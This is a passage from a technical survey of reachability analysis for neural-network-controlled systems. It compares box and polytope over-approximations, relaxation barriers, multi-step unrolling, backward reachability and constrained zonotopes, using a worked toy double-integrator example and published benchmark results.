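The largest example is a model of a component of the International Space Station, with 270 state variables and three controls. A box in this space requires 540 directions, and the computation took about 25 seconds on a desktop computer. The published plot covers only two of the 270 variables, and the paper reports no error figure. The result shows that the method can run at this size but gives little idea of how tight the box is. If the box is too loose, splitting the initial set on a uniform grid is impractical, because cutting every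 axis once would produce 2²⁷⁰ cells, or about 2 × 10⁸¹.

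## Why the sets are boxes, and where the excess comes from

Linear programming can produce sets other than boxes, though the published results can suggest otherwise. Reach-LP bounds aᵀx(t+1) for each direction a the user lists, and Everett and colleagues allow any polytope as the next set. The result is a box if the list contains only the two directions along each coordinate axis.

In the toy system, four other directions give a set half the size. After one step, the larger linear program, which keeps every neuron as a variable, gives the bounds

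−2x₁ − 3x₂ ≤ 7,  2x₁ − 3x₂ ≤ 5,  2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1,  −x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.

Four directions, each perpendicular to one side, describe a quadrilateral of area 4.5 with corners (−2, −1), (−0.5, −2), (1, −1) and (0, 1). The four axis directions give the box [−2, 1] × [−2, 1], of area 9. Either choice of directions takes four linear programs.

### Where the boxes come from

The axis directions are the usual choice partly because they enclose any bounded set. Directions that fit more closely depend on the plant, the controller and the time step. Choosing the directions for the quadrilateral, as for the exact triangle, requires knowing its shape first, which is hard with many state variables. Later methods adapt the directions automatically.

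The closed-form solution is another reason to use boxes, because it requires the current set to be a box or a ball in some other norm. From a box, the formula can bound the next state in any direction, so even a polytope with many faces needs no solver at the first step. But the second step then starts from that polytope, so the formula no longer applies. That step needs a solver, which took more than ten times as long in the 2021 tests.

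The network bounds also use boxes, because CROWN usually runs on a box around the current polytope. If the toy system's second step starts from the quadrilateral, the neuron's input lies in [−3, 1], but over the enclosing box it ranges over [−4, 2]. The largest gap in the neuron's triangle is 0.75 for the narrower range and 1.33 for the wider one. Both calculations start from the same quadrilateral, but the smallest box around the next set has area 9.2 with the narrower range and 11 with the wider one. Two linear programs per neuron could find the narrower range.

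### The case for boxes

A box needs only two numbers per state variable, or 540 for the space station model. A program can check that a box lies inside a box-shaped goal, or misses a box-shaped obstacle, just by comparing intervals. Cutting a box in half gives two boxes, so the closed form still applies after the initial set is split. Splitting also made Reach-LP competitive with Reach-SDP in the 2021 experiments.

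Jafarpour and colleagues chose boxes in *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* because their method treats the lower and upper corners of a box as the state of a new system with twice as many variables. Their plants move in continuous time, so a trajectory can leave the box only through a face. The box therefore keeps containing every trajectory that starts in it if each lower bound's rate of change is at most the smallest rate of that variable on the corresponding face, and each upper bound's is at least the largest. A single simulation of the doubled system then gives a box for every time.

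The method comes in three versions, which differ in how they bound the controller on a face:

- The global version uses one range of controls for the whole box.
- The hybrid version runs CROWN once on the box and evaluates the affine bounds on each face separately.
- The local version runs CROWN again on the faces, so the number of runs grows with the number of state variables.

For ReLU networks, the local boxes always lie inside the hybrid ones, and the hybrid boxes inside the global ones. Jafarpour and colleagues compared the three on a vehicle model with four state variables and a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The hybrid boxes were almost as small as the local ones and much smaller than the global ones. The hybrid version ran about as fast as the global version and much faster than the local one.

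For a linear plant, a further version of the interval method adds the plant's matrix to the network's bounding matrix before checking the signs of the entries. The plant's motion and the controller's response can then cancel, as they do in Reach-LP's matrix A + BK. When the bounds advance in sufficiently small fixed steps, this version gives the same boxes as Reach-LP's closed form for the same discretised plant, and it does not use a linear program.

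### What more facets gain

In 2021, Everett and colleagues tested the choice of directions by using Reach-LP to compute reachable sets with 4, 8 and 35 facets, where the set with 4 facets is the box. The sets became smaller with more facets, and the computing time grew in proportion to the number of facets. The paper plots the sets but gives no areas, so it is unclear how much smaller they became. Everett and colleagues also remark that well-chosen directions would improve both Reach-LP and Reach-SDP.

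In the toy system, adding the four diagonal directions to the four axis directions cuts the corners off the box and reduces its area from 9 to 5.5, but doubles the number of linear programs. More directions can bring the area close to 4.5 but never below it, because 4.5 is the area of the quadrilateral, which is exactly the set that the relaxation permits.

The number of directions becomes a problem with more state variables. Taking all axis directions and both diagonals for every pair of axes gives 2d² directions for d variables, which is 8 for the double integrator, 72 for the quadrotor and 145,800 for the space station model.

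### Relaxation, shape and repetition

The toy system's first step adds excess area in two ways. Relaxing the ReLU turns the exact triangle of area 3 into the quadrilateral of area 4.5. The extra region is a triangle below the exact set, and its tip at (−0.5, −2) comes from the push that the relaxation allows at the corner (1, −1). Putting a box around the quadrilateral then doubles the area to 9. This second increase comes from the box's shape and would occur without relaxation, since the smallest box around the exact set also has twice that set's area.

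Repeating the step adds a third loss, because each step starts from the previous step's box. The table gives the areas for three steps.

| Step | Exact set | Smallest box around it | Boxes with exact steps | Boxes with the linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| 2 | 2.625 | 5.25 | 8 | 20 |
| 3 | 2.48 | 5.67 | 10 | 40.9 |

The column "Boxes with exact steps" shows the wrapping effect alone. The method applies the true closed loop to every state in the current box, without relaxation, and then puts the smallest box around the result. After one step the box is [−2, 1] × [−1, 1], which contains the corner (1, 1), a state the system cannot reach. From that corner the next position would be 1, but the largest position the system can reach after two steps is 0.5. Another unreachable corner, (−2, 1), leads to a velocity of 1, while the true maximum velocity is also 0.5. States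 included only because the set is a box thus become starting states for the next step.

Wrapping happens even without a neural network. Suppose a plant with no controller rotates its state by 45 degrees at every step. A square of starting states keeps its area and returns to its original position after eight steps. But the smallest box around a square turned by 45 degrees has twice the square's area, and that box is also a square, so the next step doubles the area again. After eight steps, the computed box has 256 times the area of the true set.

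The last column of the table combines all three losses. The box after two steps is [−4, 1] × [−3, 1], with area 20, almost eight times the area of the exact set. Reach-LP with CROWN's rule for the slopes gives an area of 24. The unreachable states in the boxes also make the relaxation looser. They widen the neuron's input range from [−2, 2] at the first step to [−4, 2] at the second and [−7, 2] at the third, which increases the largest gap in its triangle from 1 to 1.33 and then 1.56.

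If the second step starts from the quadrilateral instead of its box, the final box has area 9.2 instead of 20. The smallest possible box has area 5.25, so putting a box around the first set causes almost three quarters of the excess area at the second step.

### The convex relaxation barrier

Better directions can reduce the losses from shape and wrapping, but the relaxation error remains. In 2019, Salman and colleagues studied how much methods that relax each neuron separately can reduce this error. Their framework covers any method that replaces the equation h = max(0, z) with the region between a convex function below and a concave function above, over a fixed range l ≤ z ≤ u. The triangle is the smallest such region for a ReLU, so for given ranges, the linear program with a triangle at every neuron gives the best bound that any of these methods can reach.

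Salman and colleagues proved that taking the dual of the original problem, with the exact ReLU equations in it, gives the same bound as relaxing the network first and then taking the dual. The dual adds a penalty for violating each equation, which leaves a separate small problem for every neuron, that of minimising a linear function of z and h over the ReLU's graph. This minimum equals the minimum over the triangle, because the triangle's corners lie on the graph. The paper calls this shared limit the *convex relaxation barrier*. The theorem also covers other common activation functions, such as the sigmoid, with their own smallest convex regions in place of the triangle.

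The barrier depends on the ranges l and u, so α-CROWN can beat a linear program whose ranges come from a method that needs less computation. But a narrower range gives a triangle that lies inside the old one, so if linear programs compute the best possible range for every neuron, layer by layer, no choice of slopes can do better. Salman and colleagues computed this version in their large experiment, solving two linear programs for every hidden neuron.

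They measured how far the error rates from this best linear program were from the true ones. The table shows some of the results for digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Each figure is an error rate under attack, the share of test images that some permitted change could make the network misclassify. A mixed-integer solver with a one-hour limit gave the true rate, or a range for it if time ran out.

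| Training | Change per pixel | True error rate | Best linear program | Wong and Kolter's fast bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.2–13.5% | 26.4% | 35.1% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4–48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| On attacked images | 0.1 | 16.3–34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| With Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.1 | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

In the first row, the best linear program improves on the fast bound by about 9 percentage points but remains at least 13 points above the true rate. For the network in the last row, the gap is less than 3 points. These networks are about as large as many neural network controllers, but they have 784 inputs, each with a small range. Controllers usually have a few inputs with wider ranges, so these percentages do not apply to them.

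The theorem applies to one step of a closed loop. The next state Ax + Bπ(x) + c is the output of a network with a *skip connection*, a direct link that carries x past the hidden layers, and Salman and colleagues say that their results extend to such networks. For any facet direction, the larger linear program therefore gives the best bound that relaxing neurons one at a time allows. For the toy system's lowest velocity, Reach-LP already gives this bound.

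Several steps in a row form a deeper network with more skip connections, so the barrier exists there too. For two steps of the toy system, the barrier is a box of area 9.2, obtained by starting the second step from the quadrilateral. The step-by-step boxes reach an area of 20. The same triangles can remove most of their excess, either with better-fitting sets or by bounding both steps at once. Reducing the area from 9.2 towards 5.25 requires more than the triangles.

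Splitting the initial set is one way to reduce the excess, because each cell has its own, tighter barrier. Another is to relate neurons to each other, as Reach-SDP does. Salman and colleagues note that semidefinite bounds fall outside their framework and are sometimes looser than the linear program's, for example when a layer has a single neuron. In the toy system, however, the sum-of-squares bound on velocity was tighter than the linear program's despite the single neuron.

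They also warn that the ranges get looser from layer to layer, which can become a problem for recurrent networks. A closed loop resembles a recurrent network because it applies the same controller at every step.

### Relaxing a neuron together with its inputs

A linear program can also pass the barrier if it uses more information about each neuron. The triangle depends only on the weighted sum z, not the individual inputs that produced it. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) describes the smallest convex region that contains every possible combination of a neuron's inputs and output when each input has its own interval.

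For the toy neuron on the starting square, the lower sides h ≥ 0 and h ≥ x₁ + x₂ stay the same. The upper side h ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 gives way to two inequalities:

h ≤ 1 + x₁ and h ≤ 1 + x₂.

The old upper bound is the average of the two new ones, so it is weaker than both together. At the corner (1, −1), the old bound allows a push of 1, while h ≤ 1 + x₂ forces the push to be 0. With the new bounds, the lowest velocity is −1, and a linear program with suitable directions returns the exact triangle of area 3.

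In general, a neuron has many such inequalities, and a short procedure finds the tightest one at a given point x. Suppose all weights are positive and input i lies between Lᵢ and Uᵢ. (For a negative weight, the two ends change places.)

1. Set every input to its upper end, which gives the largest pre-activation.
2. Sort the inputs by how far up their intervals they lie at the point x, lowest first.
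3. Move the inputs to their lower ends in this order, as long as the pre-activation does not become negative. Let I be the set of inputs moved, ℓ the pre-activation that remains, and j the next input in the order.
4. The inequality is h ≤ Σᵢ wᵢ(xᵢ − Lᵢ) + ℓ(xⱼ − Lⱼ)/(Uⱼ − Lⱼ), where the sum runs over the inputs in I.

At the corner (1, −1) in the toy example, x₂ comes first in the order. Moving x₂ to −1 leaves a pre-activation of 0, and moving x₁ as well would make the pre-activation negative, so the inequality is h ≤ 1 + x₂.

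A neuron with 6 inputs can have up to 60 of these inequalities, and one with 32 inputs up to about 9.6 billion. A program can add just the ones that its current solution violates, and Tjandraatmadja and colleagues show that finding the most violated inequality takes time proportional to the number of inputs. They also prove that, for some neurons and input points, the triangle permits an output that is too high by an amount proportional to the number of inputs. On image classifiers, a fast propagation algorithm that used the new inequalities did better than the full linear program with triangles.

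The region is the smallest possible only if the inputs fill a box, which is a reason to use boxes as state sets for closed loops. It is exact only for each neuron on its own, so a network with several neurons still has a relaxation error. A better relaxation also does not prevent wrapping. For the toy system, which has a single neuron, the new inequalities make every step from a box exact, but a method that boxes each set would still give the areas 6, 8 and 10 in the table of losses. The smallest boxes around the exact sets have areas 6, 5.25 and 5.67.

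### Functions that single-neuron relaxations cannot bound exactly

Many networks can compute the same function, and some are easier to bound than others, so one could try to avoid the relaxation error by rewriting the controller as an equivalent network. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) studied when this is possible. They call a relaxation *precise* for a network if the computed minimum and maximum equal the true ones on every input box. They ask which continuous piecewise linear functions have at least one network for which the relaxation is precise.

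| Relaxation | Monotone, one input | Convex, one input | Any, one input | Several inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | yes | no | no | no |
| CROWN with slope 0 or 1 | yes | yes | open | no |
| Triangle | yes | yes | open | no |
| Several neurons jointly | yes | yes | yes | no result |

A "yes" means that every function of that kind has a suitable network, and a "no" means that at least one does not. For convex functions of one input, CROWN with a fixed slope and the triangle both succeed, but the triangle is precise for exponentially more of the networks that compute a given function.

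With two inputs, the triangle relaxation cannot bound even max(x, y) exactly. The obvious network computes y + ReLU(x − y). If x and y both lie in [0, 1], the triangle gives the upper bound (x + y + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5, although the true maximum is 1. Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network for this function is precise under the triangle relaxation. This is surprising because max(x, y) never decreases in either input, so its values at two corners of a box give its exact range.

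This function appears in the toy system, whose next velocity, x₂ − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), equals min(x₂, −x₁), or −max(−x₂, x₁). So for any network that computes the toy controller, the linear program gets the range of the next velocity wrong on some box of states. Yet the triangle gives the exact range of the original controller's output on every box. The error appears only when the plant adds x₂ to that output, so precise bounds for a controller alone do not guarantee precise bounds for the closed loop.

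The inequalities of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues bound this velocity exactly on every box. They describe their method as a single-neuron relaxation, but Baader and colleagues count any method that considers several inputs jointly as a multi-neuron one, so the exact bound does not contradict the theorem. The theorem's positive result for multi-neuron relaxations covers functions of one input, which for a closed loop means a plant with a single state variable.

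The impossibility result also applies only to exact bounds. Baader and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that, for any continuous function on a bounded region and any tolerance, there is a ReLU network on which even interval arithmetic bounds the function's range to within that tolerance on every box. Applying this to a closed loop would require such a network for the whole map from one state to the next. The theorem does not guarantee that changing the controller's weights is enough, because the plant's matrices stay fixed.

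## Better-fitting polytopes and several steps at once, 2022–2024

For two steps of the toy system, the triangle relaxation permits a box of area 9.2, but putting a box around each step gives one of area 20. *Unrolling* closes this gap by bounding the state after k steps directly from the initial set, so it needs no facet directions for the intermediate sets.

### Two steps in one linear program

Unrolling connects k copies of the plant and controller in sequence, so that the output state of one copy is the input to the next. The result is a ReLU network with k times as many neurons, and the linear program that keeps every neuron as a variable applies to it without modification.

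For two steps of the toy system, let h be the strength of the first push and g the strength of the second. The state after one step is y = (x₁ + x₂ − 0.5h, x₂ − h), and the constraints are

- −1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1;
- h ≥ 0, h ≥ x₁ + x₂, h ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1;
- g ≥ 0, g ≥ y₁ + y₂, g ≤ (y₁ + y₂ + 3)/4.

Two smaller linear programs over the first two lines give the range [−3, 1] for the second neuron's input, which the last line uses. The final state is (y₁ + y₂ − 0.5g, y₂ − g). Maximising and minimising each coordinate gives the box [−3, 0.5] × [−2.125, 0.5], of area 9.2. The smallest possible box is [−3, 0.5] × [−1, 0.5], of area 5.25, so three of the four edges are exact.

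Boxing the first step loses more because the box has a corner at (−2, −2), which combines the leftmost position with the lowest velocity. From there the cart would move to −4. In the unrolled program, no single start leads to that corner. Reaching a position of −2 requires a start at (−1, −1), where the relaxation allows no push and the velocity stays at −1, while reaching a velocity of −2 requires a start at (1, −1), which puts the cart at −0.5.

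The difference grows with the number of steps, as the areas of the boxes show:

| Step | Smallest box around the exact set | Unrolled linear program | One step at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 5.25 | 9.2 | 20 |
| 3 | 5.67 | 12.1 | 40.9 |

The unrolled boxes still become looser, because the error in each triangle widens the input ranges of later neurons.

CROWN can also run on the chain, substituting backwards through both steps. With its usual rule for the slopes, it gives the box [−3, 1] × [−2.125, 1], which has area 12.5, compared with 24 for Reach-LP run one step at a time. Choosing the slopes separately for each edge reduces the area to 9.2, the same as the linear program's.

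### When unrolling is guaranteed to help

Unrolling can loosen the bounds, as Chen, Preciado and Fazlyab (2022) showed in *One-Shot Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Dynamical Systems*. They trained a ReLU network to imitate an oscillator with two state variables and bounded two steps of it with forward bound propagation, which carries affine bounds from the input towards the output. Unrolling both steps gave a looser box than bounding them one at a time, but it gave a tighter box with backward substitution, as in CROWN.

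Chen and colleagues then proved that unrolling is at least as tight if the facet directions are fixed in advance and the bounding method is *separable*. A separable method solves an optimisation problem in which each layer has its own constraints linking its outputs to its inputs, and layers share no extra variables. The triangle relaxation and the exact encoding with binary variables are both separable. So is backward substitution, because it exactly solves a linear program with one line above and one line below each neuron. They could find no such optimisation problem that forward propagation solves. Semidefinite methods that link neurons in different layers are not separable.

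The proof starts with any point of the unrolled problem, meaning an initial state and values for all the neurons that together satisfy the constraints. The intermediate state satisfies every inequality of the intermediate polytope, because each offset of that polytope is a maximum over all such points. The second half of the point is therefore also allowed in the step-by-step problem. Since the unrolled problem maximises over no more points than the step-by-step one, its maximum cannot be larger.

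The argument assumes that both problems relax each neuron in the same way. Tighter input ranges never loosen the triangle relaxation, but they may cause CROWN's rule to switch a neuron's slope from 1 to 0, which can loosen the bound in some directions. Strictly, the guarantee holds for CROWN only when the slopes are fixed.

The proof also shows that the loss arises because the intermediate polytope has only finitely many faces. More faces mean less loss. In Chen and colleagues' plots for the oscillator, the gap was smaller with eight directions than with four. In the toy system, starting the second step from the quadrilateral loses nothing compared with unrolling.

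### What unrolling costs

The program for step t contains t copies of the network. Bounding every step from 1 to 8 therefore takes 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 copies, compared with 8 when each step starts from the previous set. Solving time grows faster than the number of copies, because one large linear program usually takes longer than several small ones with the same total size.

Chen and colleagues measured this on a cart balancing a pole, with four state variables, using the linear program with triangles. A network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons represented the whole closed loop. Bounding eight steps took 161.3 seconds of solver time unrolled and 3.1 seconds one step at a time. The step-by-step boxes soon became too large to be useful, while the unrolled ones stayed informative for 30 steps.

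In a second test, they kept the controller separate, added a network for the nonlinear part of the cart's motion, and allowed a disturbance of up to 0.05 at every step, so each copy had its own disturbance variables. With backward substitution instead of a solver, three steps took 2.22 seconds with unrolling and 1.01 seconds without it. The unrolled boxes were again tighter, but after three steps both sets of boxes were too loose to be worth plotting, because unrolling cannot make up for a weak relaxation.

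Chen and colleagues recommend unrolling as many steps as time and memory allow. That number may be too small for a vehicle that must stay safe over dozens of steps.

### Alternating cheap and tight sets

In *OVERT*, Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues (2021) had already combined the two approaches. They call a set *concrete* if the method writes it down explicitly, for example as a box, and starts the next step from it. In a *symbolic* calculation, the intermediate states remain variables linked by constraints, as in unrolling. Their hybrid method computes concrete sets for most steps and at intervals replaces one with a symbolic set, calculated by unrolling the steps since the previous symbolic set. With the schedule 5, 10, 5, the symbolic sets fall at steps 5, 15 and 20.

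The concrete sets in between are still useful because each step's relaxation needs a region on which it is valid, and the concrete set for that step provides one. The symbolic calculation reuses all these relaxations, so loose concrete sets loosen its bounds but don't make them unsound.

On the toy system, unrolling two steps, putting a box around the result, and taking a third step from that box gives a final area of 18.0, compared with 12.1 for unrolling all three steps and 40.9 for taking each step separately.

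OVERT was built for nonlinear plants. It encloses functions such as the sine between piecewise linear bounds and solves mixed-integer programs that represent the controller exactly, so its error comes from the bounds on the plant and from the boxes. The schedule works equally well with linear programs.

Sidrane and colleagues also describe a safety check that doesn't require describing the final set. It adds the unsafe set's inequalities to the unrolled constraints and tests whether any point satisfies them all. If none does, the system is safe at that step. For the toy system, even the smallest box after one step could not rule out the region x₁ ≥ 0.5, x₂ ≥ 0.5. A single run of the linear program with triangles rules it out without anyone having to find the direction (2, 1) beforehand, because the constraints imply 2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, which no point in the region satisfies.

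### Unrolling only where a set hits an obstacle

A fixed schedule takes no account of where the obstacles are. It may spend time tightening sets in open space and leave a loose one beside a wall. Rober and How (2024), in *Constraint-Aware Refinement for Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Loops*, let the safety constraints decide instead. Their algorithm, CARV, works as follows:

1. Compute the next set as a concrete box from the previous one.
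2. If the box avoids all unsafe states, keep it, however loose it is, and return to step 1.
3. Otherwise, look back up to k steps for a set that an earlier refinement has already tightened, and recompute the current box by unrolling from there.
4. If that fails, go back to the initial set and recompute a chain of boxes leading to the current step, each unrolled over at most k steps.
5. If the box still touches an unsafe state, stop without a proof.

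They tested it with CROWN's bounds for 30 steps on a double integrator and 52 steps on a ground robot. The robot moves at constant speed, and a network with hidden layers of 40, 20 and 10 neurons steers it around two circular obstacles. Because the robot's motion is nonlinear, they also had to use CROWN to relax the sine and cosine of its heading.

| Method | Double integrator (seconds) | Ground robot (seconds) |
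|---|---|---|
| Partitioning the initial set | 20.8 | 540 |
| Unrolling every step from the start | 29.4 | out of memory |
| Fixed schedule, unrolling every 10 steps | 1.8, no proof | 9.7, no proof |
| CARV | 3.1 | 9.3 |

Rober and How found by trial and error that partitioning the robot's initial set took 6 × 6 × 18 cells, which used all 32 gigabytes of memory. Full unrolling completed 40 steps before memory ran out. CARV used only concrete boxes for the first 35 steps, until a box touched the second obstacle.

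Choosing a schedule is difficult. Of the intervals Rober and How tried for the robot, from 6 to 24 steps, the fixed schedule succeeded only with 8. Shorter intervals left too much wrapping. Longer ones probably failed because more concrete boxes lay between the tight ones, giving the boxes more steps over which to grow. CARV succeeded with every limit k of at least 8. Sidrane and Tumova's method TTT (2024), as Rober and How describe it, sets the schedule to fit a time budget, but it does not consider the obstacles either.

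The fixed schedule failed when the radii of both obstacles grew by 0.002. The same partition as before worked for increases up to 0.11, and CARV worked up to 0.20 with k = 10 and 0.29 with k = 24. No method that returns boxes could have worked beyond 0.33, because the corners of even the smallest boxes would then touch an obstacle.

### Facet directions from the weights

In *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2022) use the weights of the plant and the network to compute new facet directions at each step.

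They first rewrite the closed loop as a single ReLU network without a skip connection, since many bounding tools require this form. The state has to pass through the hidden layers unchanged, which is possible because

x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

Each hidden layer has two extra neurons per state variable, and a last layer with the matrix [A −A B] computes the next state. This also avoids bounding Ax and Bπ(x) separately and then adding the two sets, the step that turned the toy system's exact triangle into a hexagon.

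The rewriting is exact, but its relaxation has an error that the original form does not. If x is in [−1, 1], both extra neurons are unstable, and at x = 0 their triangles allow the difference to be anything from −0.5 to 0.5. Splitting the range at zero removes this error.

The facet directions come from carrying inequalities through each layer. Suppose a polytope consists of all x with Cx ≤ d, and the layer computes y = Wx + b. If W has an inverse, then x = W⁻¹(y − b), and substituting this gives

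CW⁻¹y ≤ d + CW⁻¹b.

The rows of CW⁻¹ are therefore exactly the facet directions of the image. Most layers do not have an invertible matrix, so Entesari and Fazlyab replace W⁻¹ with the *pseudo-inverse* W†, which exists for every matrix and equals the inverse when there is one. The details depend on the layer:

- If a layer has more outputs than inputs, the image is flat. The method adds pairs of opposite directions at right angles to it, and for a matrix of full rank the directions are again exact.
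- If a layer has fewer outputs than inputs, the rows of CW† are only a good guess.
- After a ReLU, the method adds one direction per neuron, because no output can be negative.

At the end it discards directions that are less than about 11.5 degrees from others (a cosine above 0.98). Entesari and Fazlyab got better results by finding directions for Ax and Bπ(x) separately and using both lists.

For the toy system's first step, the plant's matrix A turns the square's four directions into ±(1, −1) and ±(0, 1), and the controller and B contribute ±(1, 2) and ±(2, −1). With the best possible offsets, these eight directions give a quadrilateral with corners (−2, −1), (1, −1), (1.6, 0.2) and (0, 1). Its area is 4.2, compared with 3 for the exact triangle and 6 for the smallest box. The eight include two of the triangle's three directions but not (2, 1). The side facing that direction is the image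 of the square's top edge when the neuron is on, so its direction depends on the plant and controller together, and the two separate lists miss it.

Once the directions are chosen, each offset is the maximum of aᵀx(t) over the initial set. Entesari and Fazlyab unroll the dynamics and find this maximum by *branch and bound*, a search that splits the initial box and discards pieces that cannot contain the maximum. *Closing the Loop (2026)* applies branch and bound to closed loops with nonlinear plants. Each offset is computed directly from the initial set, so the shape of one polytope adds no error to the next. The search can get as close to the true maximum as desired, so the excess comes mainly from the choice of directions.

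The comparison with Reach-LP used the two plants from the Reach-SDP tests. On the double integrator, with the same network size and initial set as those tests, the adaptive method bounded 74 directions in 9.96 seconds. Reach-LP bounded four directions per step and took 1.08 seconds with guided splitting or 5.95 seconds with a uniform grid. In the plots, the adaptive polytopes fit much more closely, especially at later steps.

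For the quadrotor, 12 steps took 213.67 seconds and used 426 directions. Reach-LP took 18.8 seconds with guided splitting, but with a uniform grid it had not finished after 27 hours. An earlier branch-and-bound method, which bounded the network by how fast its output can change, took 2,170 seconds. The adaptive sets were still tight at the last step, but the initial set was tiny, at most 0.1 wide in each position and 0.0002 in each velocity. Entesari and Fazlyab give no areas or error figures, so their results show the extra computing time more precisely than the improvement in fit. They also warn that splitting the initial set can grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

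### Working backwards from an unsafe set

The benefit of treating several steps together is clearer in the numerical results for the backward problem, which is to over-approximate the set of states that lead into an unsafe set. If the initial set does not overlap this over-approximation, the system is safe.

Rober, Everett and How (2022), in *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops*, introduced BReach-LP, a linear-programming method. As in the 2021 backward method, each step back starts by finding a box from the control limits alone and computing CROWN's affine bounds over that box. BReach-LP then keeps both x and u as variables, and requires Ax + Bu + c to lie in the target and u to lie between the affine bounds at x. Minimising and maximising each state variable under these constraints gives a smaller box.

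That box becomes the target for the next step back. Errors compound, as they do in forward analysis, because a state may enter the box without going on to reach the unsafe set.

A second algorithm, ReBReach-LP, runs BReach-LP and then goes over the steps again with more constraints. A state counts only if a sequence of states and controls connects it to the original target, passes through every box on the way, and satisfies the affine bounds at each step. On the double integrator, this cut the error at the final step from 21.96 to 2.74, while the running time rose from 1.35 to 3.38 seconds. Rober and colleagues measured the error the same way as in the 2021 experiments.

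This improvement comes partly from linking the steps and partly from running CROWN in the second pass on the smaller boxes that the first pass found. The longer follow-up paper, *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, helps separate the two effects because its algorithm HyBReach-LP uses the multi-step constraints in the first pass and has no second pass.

| Algorithm | Final error | Runtime with faster code (seconds) |
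|---|---|---|
| BReach-LP | 24.5 | 0.86 |
| HyBReach-LP | 4.68 | 0.84 |
| ReBReach-LP | 2.97 | 1.43 |

Linking the steps accounts for most of the reduction, and with the faster code it took no extra time. CROWN has already replaced the network with affine bounds, so these linear programs have few variables, and linking several steps takes far less computation than in the cart-pole test.

Computing sets backwards can also prove safety where forward sets fail for reasons unrelated to relaxation error. Rober and colleagues considered a robot that starts straight in front of an obstacle and passes above it from some starting positions and below it from others. Any convex set containing both groups of trajectories also contains the obstacle between them. Reach-LP failed to prove safety with a 4 × 4 grid, and a finer grid would help only if its cells divided exactly where the controller switches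 between passing above and below. BReach-LP, which works backwards, proved safety over nine steps in 2.35 seconds.

The follow-up paper did the same for a quadrotor with six state variables. With uniform splitting, the smallest grid that gave a proof had 5⁶ = 15,625 cells, and the computation took 3,796 seconds. Faster code and skipping unnecessary linear programs reduced this to 1,365 seconds, and guided splitting reduced it to 28 seconds.

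Facet directions are easier to choose in this direction of time. Everett, Bunel and Omidshafiei (2022), in *DRIP*, start CROWN's backward substitution from the facets of the target. If the target is the set of x with Cx ≤ d, this gives a matrix M and a vector n such that

Mx(t) + n ≤ Cx(t+1) ≤ d.

Every state that leads into the target therefore satisfies Mx(t) ≤ d − n. Each facet of the target gives one inequality for the earlier set, and no linear program is needed.

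Suppose the goal is to find the states in the toy system's starting square that reach a position of at least 0.5 after one step. With α = 1, the affine bound is x₁(t+1) ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2, so these states must satisfy x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1. Within the square, this inequality describes a triangle of area 0.5, which is exactly the set of states sought. The smallest box around the triangle, [0, 1] × [0, 1], has twice the area.

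DRIP then repeats the calculation on the smaller set, where the relaxation is tighter. It writes each state as a weighted average of the polytope's corners and treats this averaging as an extra first layer of the network, so CROWN can run without first putting a box around the polytope. On the double integrator, these changes reduced BReach-LP's error by a factor of 371 with a similar running time of about 0.3 seconds, without splitting any sets. Repeating the relaxation with boxes reduced the error only for the first five rounds.

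In the robot example, DRIP divided the obstacle into four cells and refined the result 15 times. The computed set of states that lead into the obstacle in one step then lay inside the obstacle, so a robot that starts outside can never enter it.

The number of facets can grow quickly because each round adds one inequality per facet of the target, and the resulting polytope becomes the target for the next step back. In the worst case, the count is on the order of n^T times the number of state variables, for n rounds and T steps. Finding a polytope's corners also takes a lot of computation in many dimensions. A variant called DRIP-HPoly avoids finding them by running CROWN on a surrounding box, which gives looser sets. Enclosing the polytope in a simpler one after each step would limit the number of facets but add some wrapping. This was unnecessary in the experiments on systems with two state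 variables.

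## Exact sets and branch and bound, 2022–2026

Linear programming methods normally describe a set by its faces, so a person or a rule has to choose the directions of those faces. In 2022, Zhang and Xu instead used constrained zonotopes for linear plants. A constrained zonotope describes a set by how its points are generated, which preserves the set's shape and requires no choice of directions.

### A slice of a cube

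A *constrained zonotope* is the set of all points

x = c + Gξ, where −1 ≤ ξᵢ ≤ 1 for every i and Eξ = d.

The vector ξ ranges over a cube, and the equations Eξ = d restrict it to a flat slice of that cube. The matrix G and the vector c map this slice into the state space. Every polytope can be described this way. A linear map changes only c and G, so applying a layer's weights or the plant's matrices to the set takes one matrix multiplication and adds no error.

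For the toy system's starting square, x₁ = ξ₁ and x₂ = ξ₂, and there are no equations. The neuron needs more work, because the triangle relaxation consists of inequalities and a constrained zonotope allows only equations within the cube. Zhang and Xu therefore add four variables for each unstable neuron. One gives the neuron's output, and the other three turn the triangle's three inequalities into equations. For the toy neuron, the output is h = 2ξ₃, and the equations are

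- ξ₃ + ξ₄ = 1,
- 2ξ₃ + 4ξ₅ = ξ₁ + ξ₂ + 4,
- 4ξ₃ + 4ξ₆ = ξ₁ + ξ₂ − 2.

Since ξ₄ ≤ 1, the first equation gives ξ₃ ≥ 0 and hence h ≥ 0. Similarly, ξ₅ ≤ 1 gives h ≥ x₁ + x₂, and ξ₆ ≥ −1 gives h ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1.

The next state is (ξ₁ + ξ₂ − ξ₃, ξ₂ − 2ξ₃). The state and the control both depend on ξ₁ and ξ₂, so they stay linked. Adding separate sets for Ax and Bπ(x) would break this link and give the hexagon of area 10. The constrained zonotope is the quadrilateral of area 4.5, which is exactly the set that the triangle permits.

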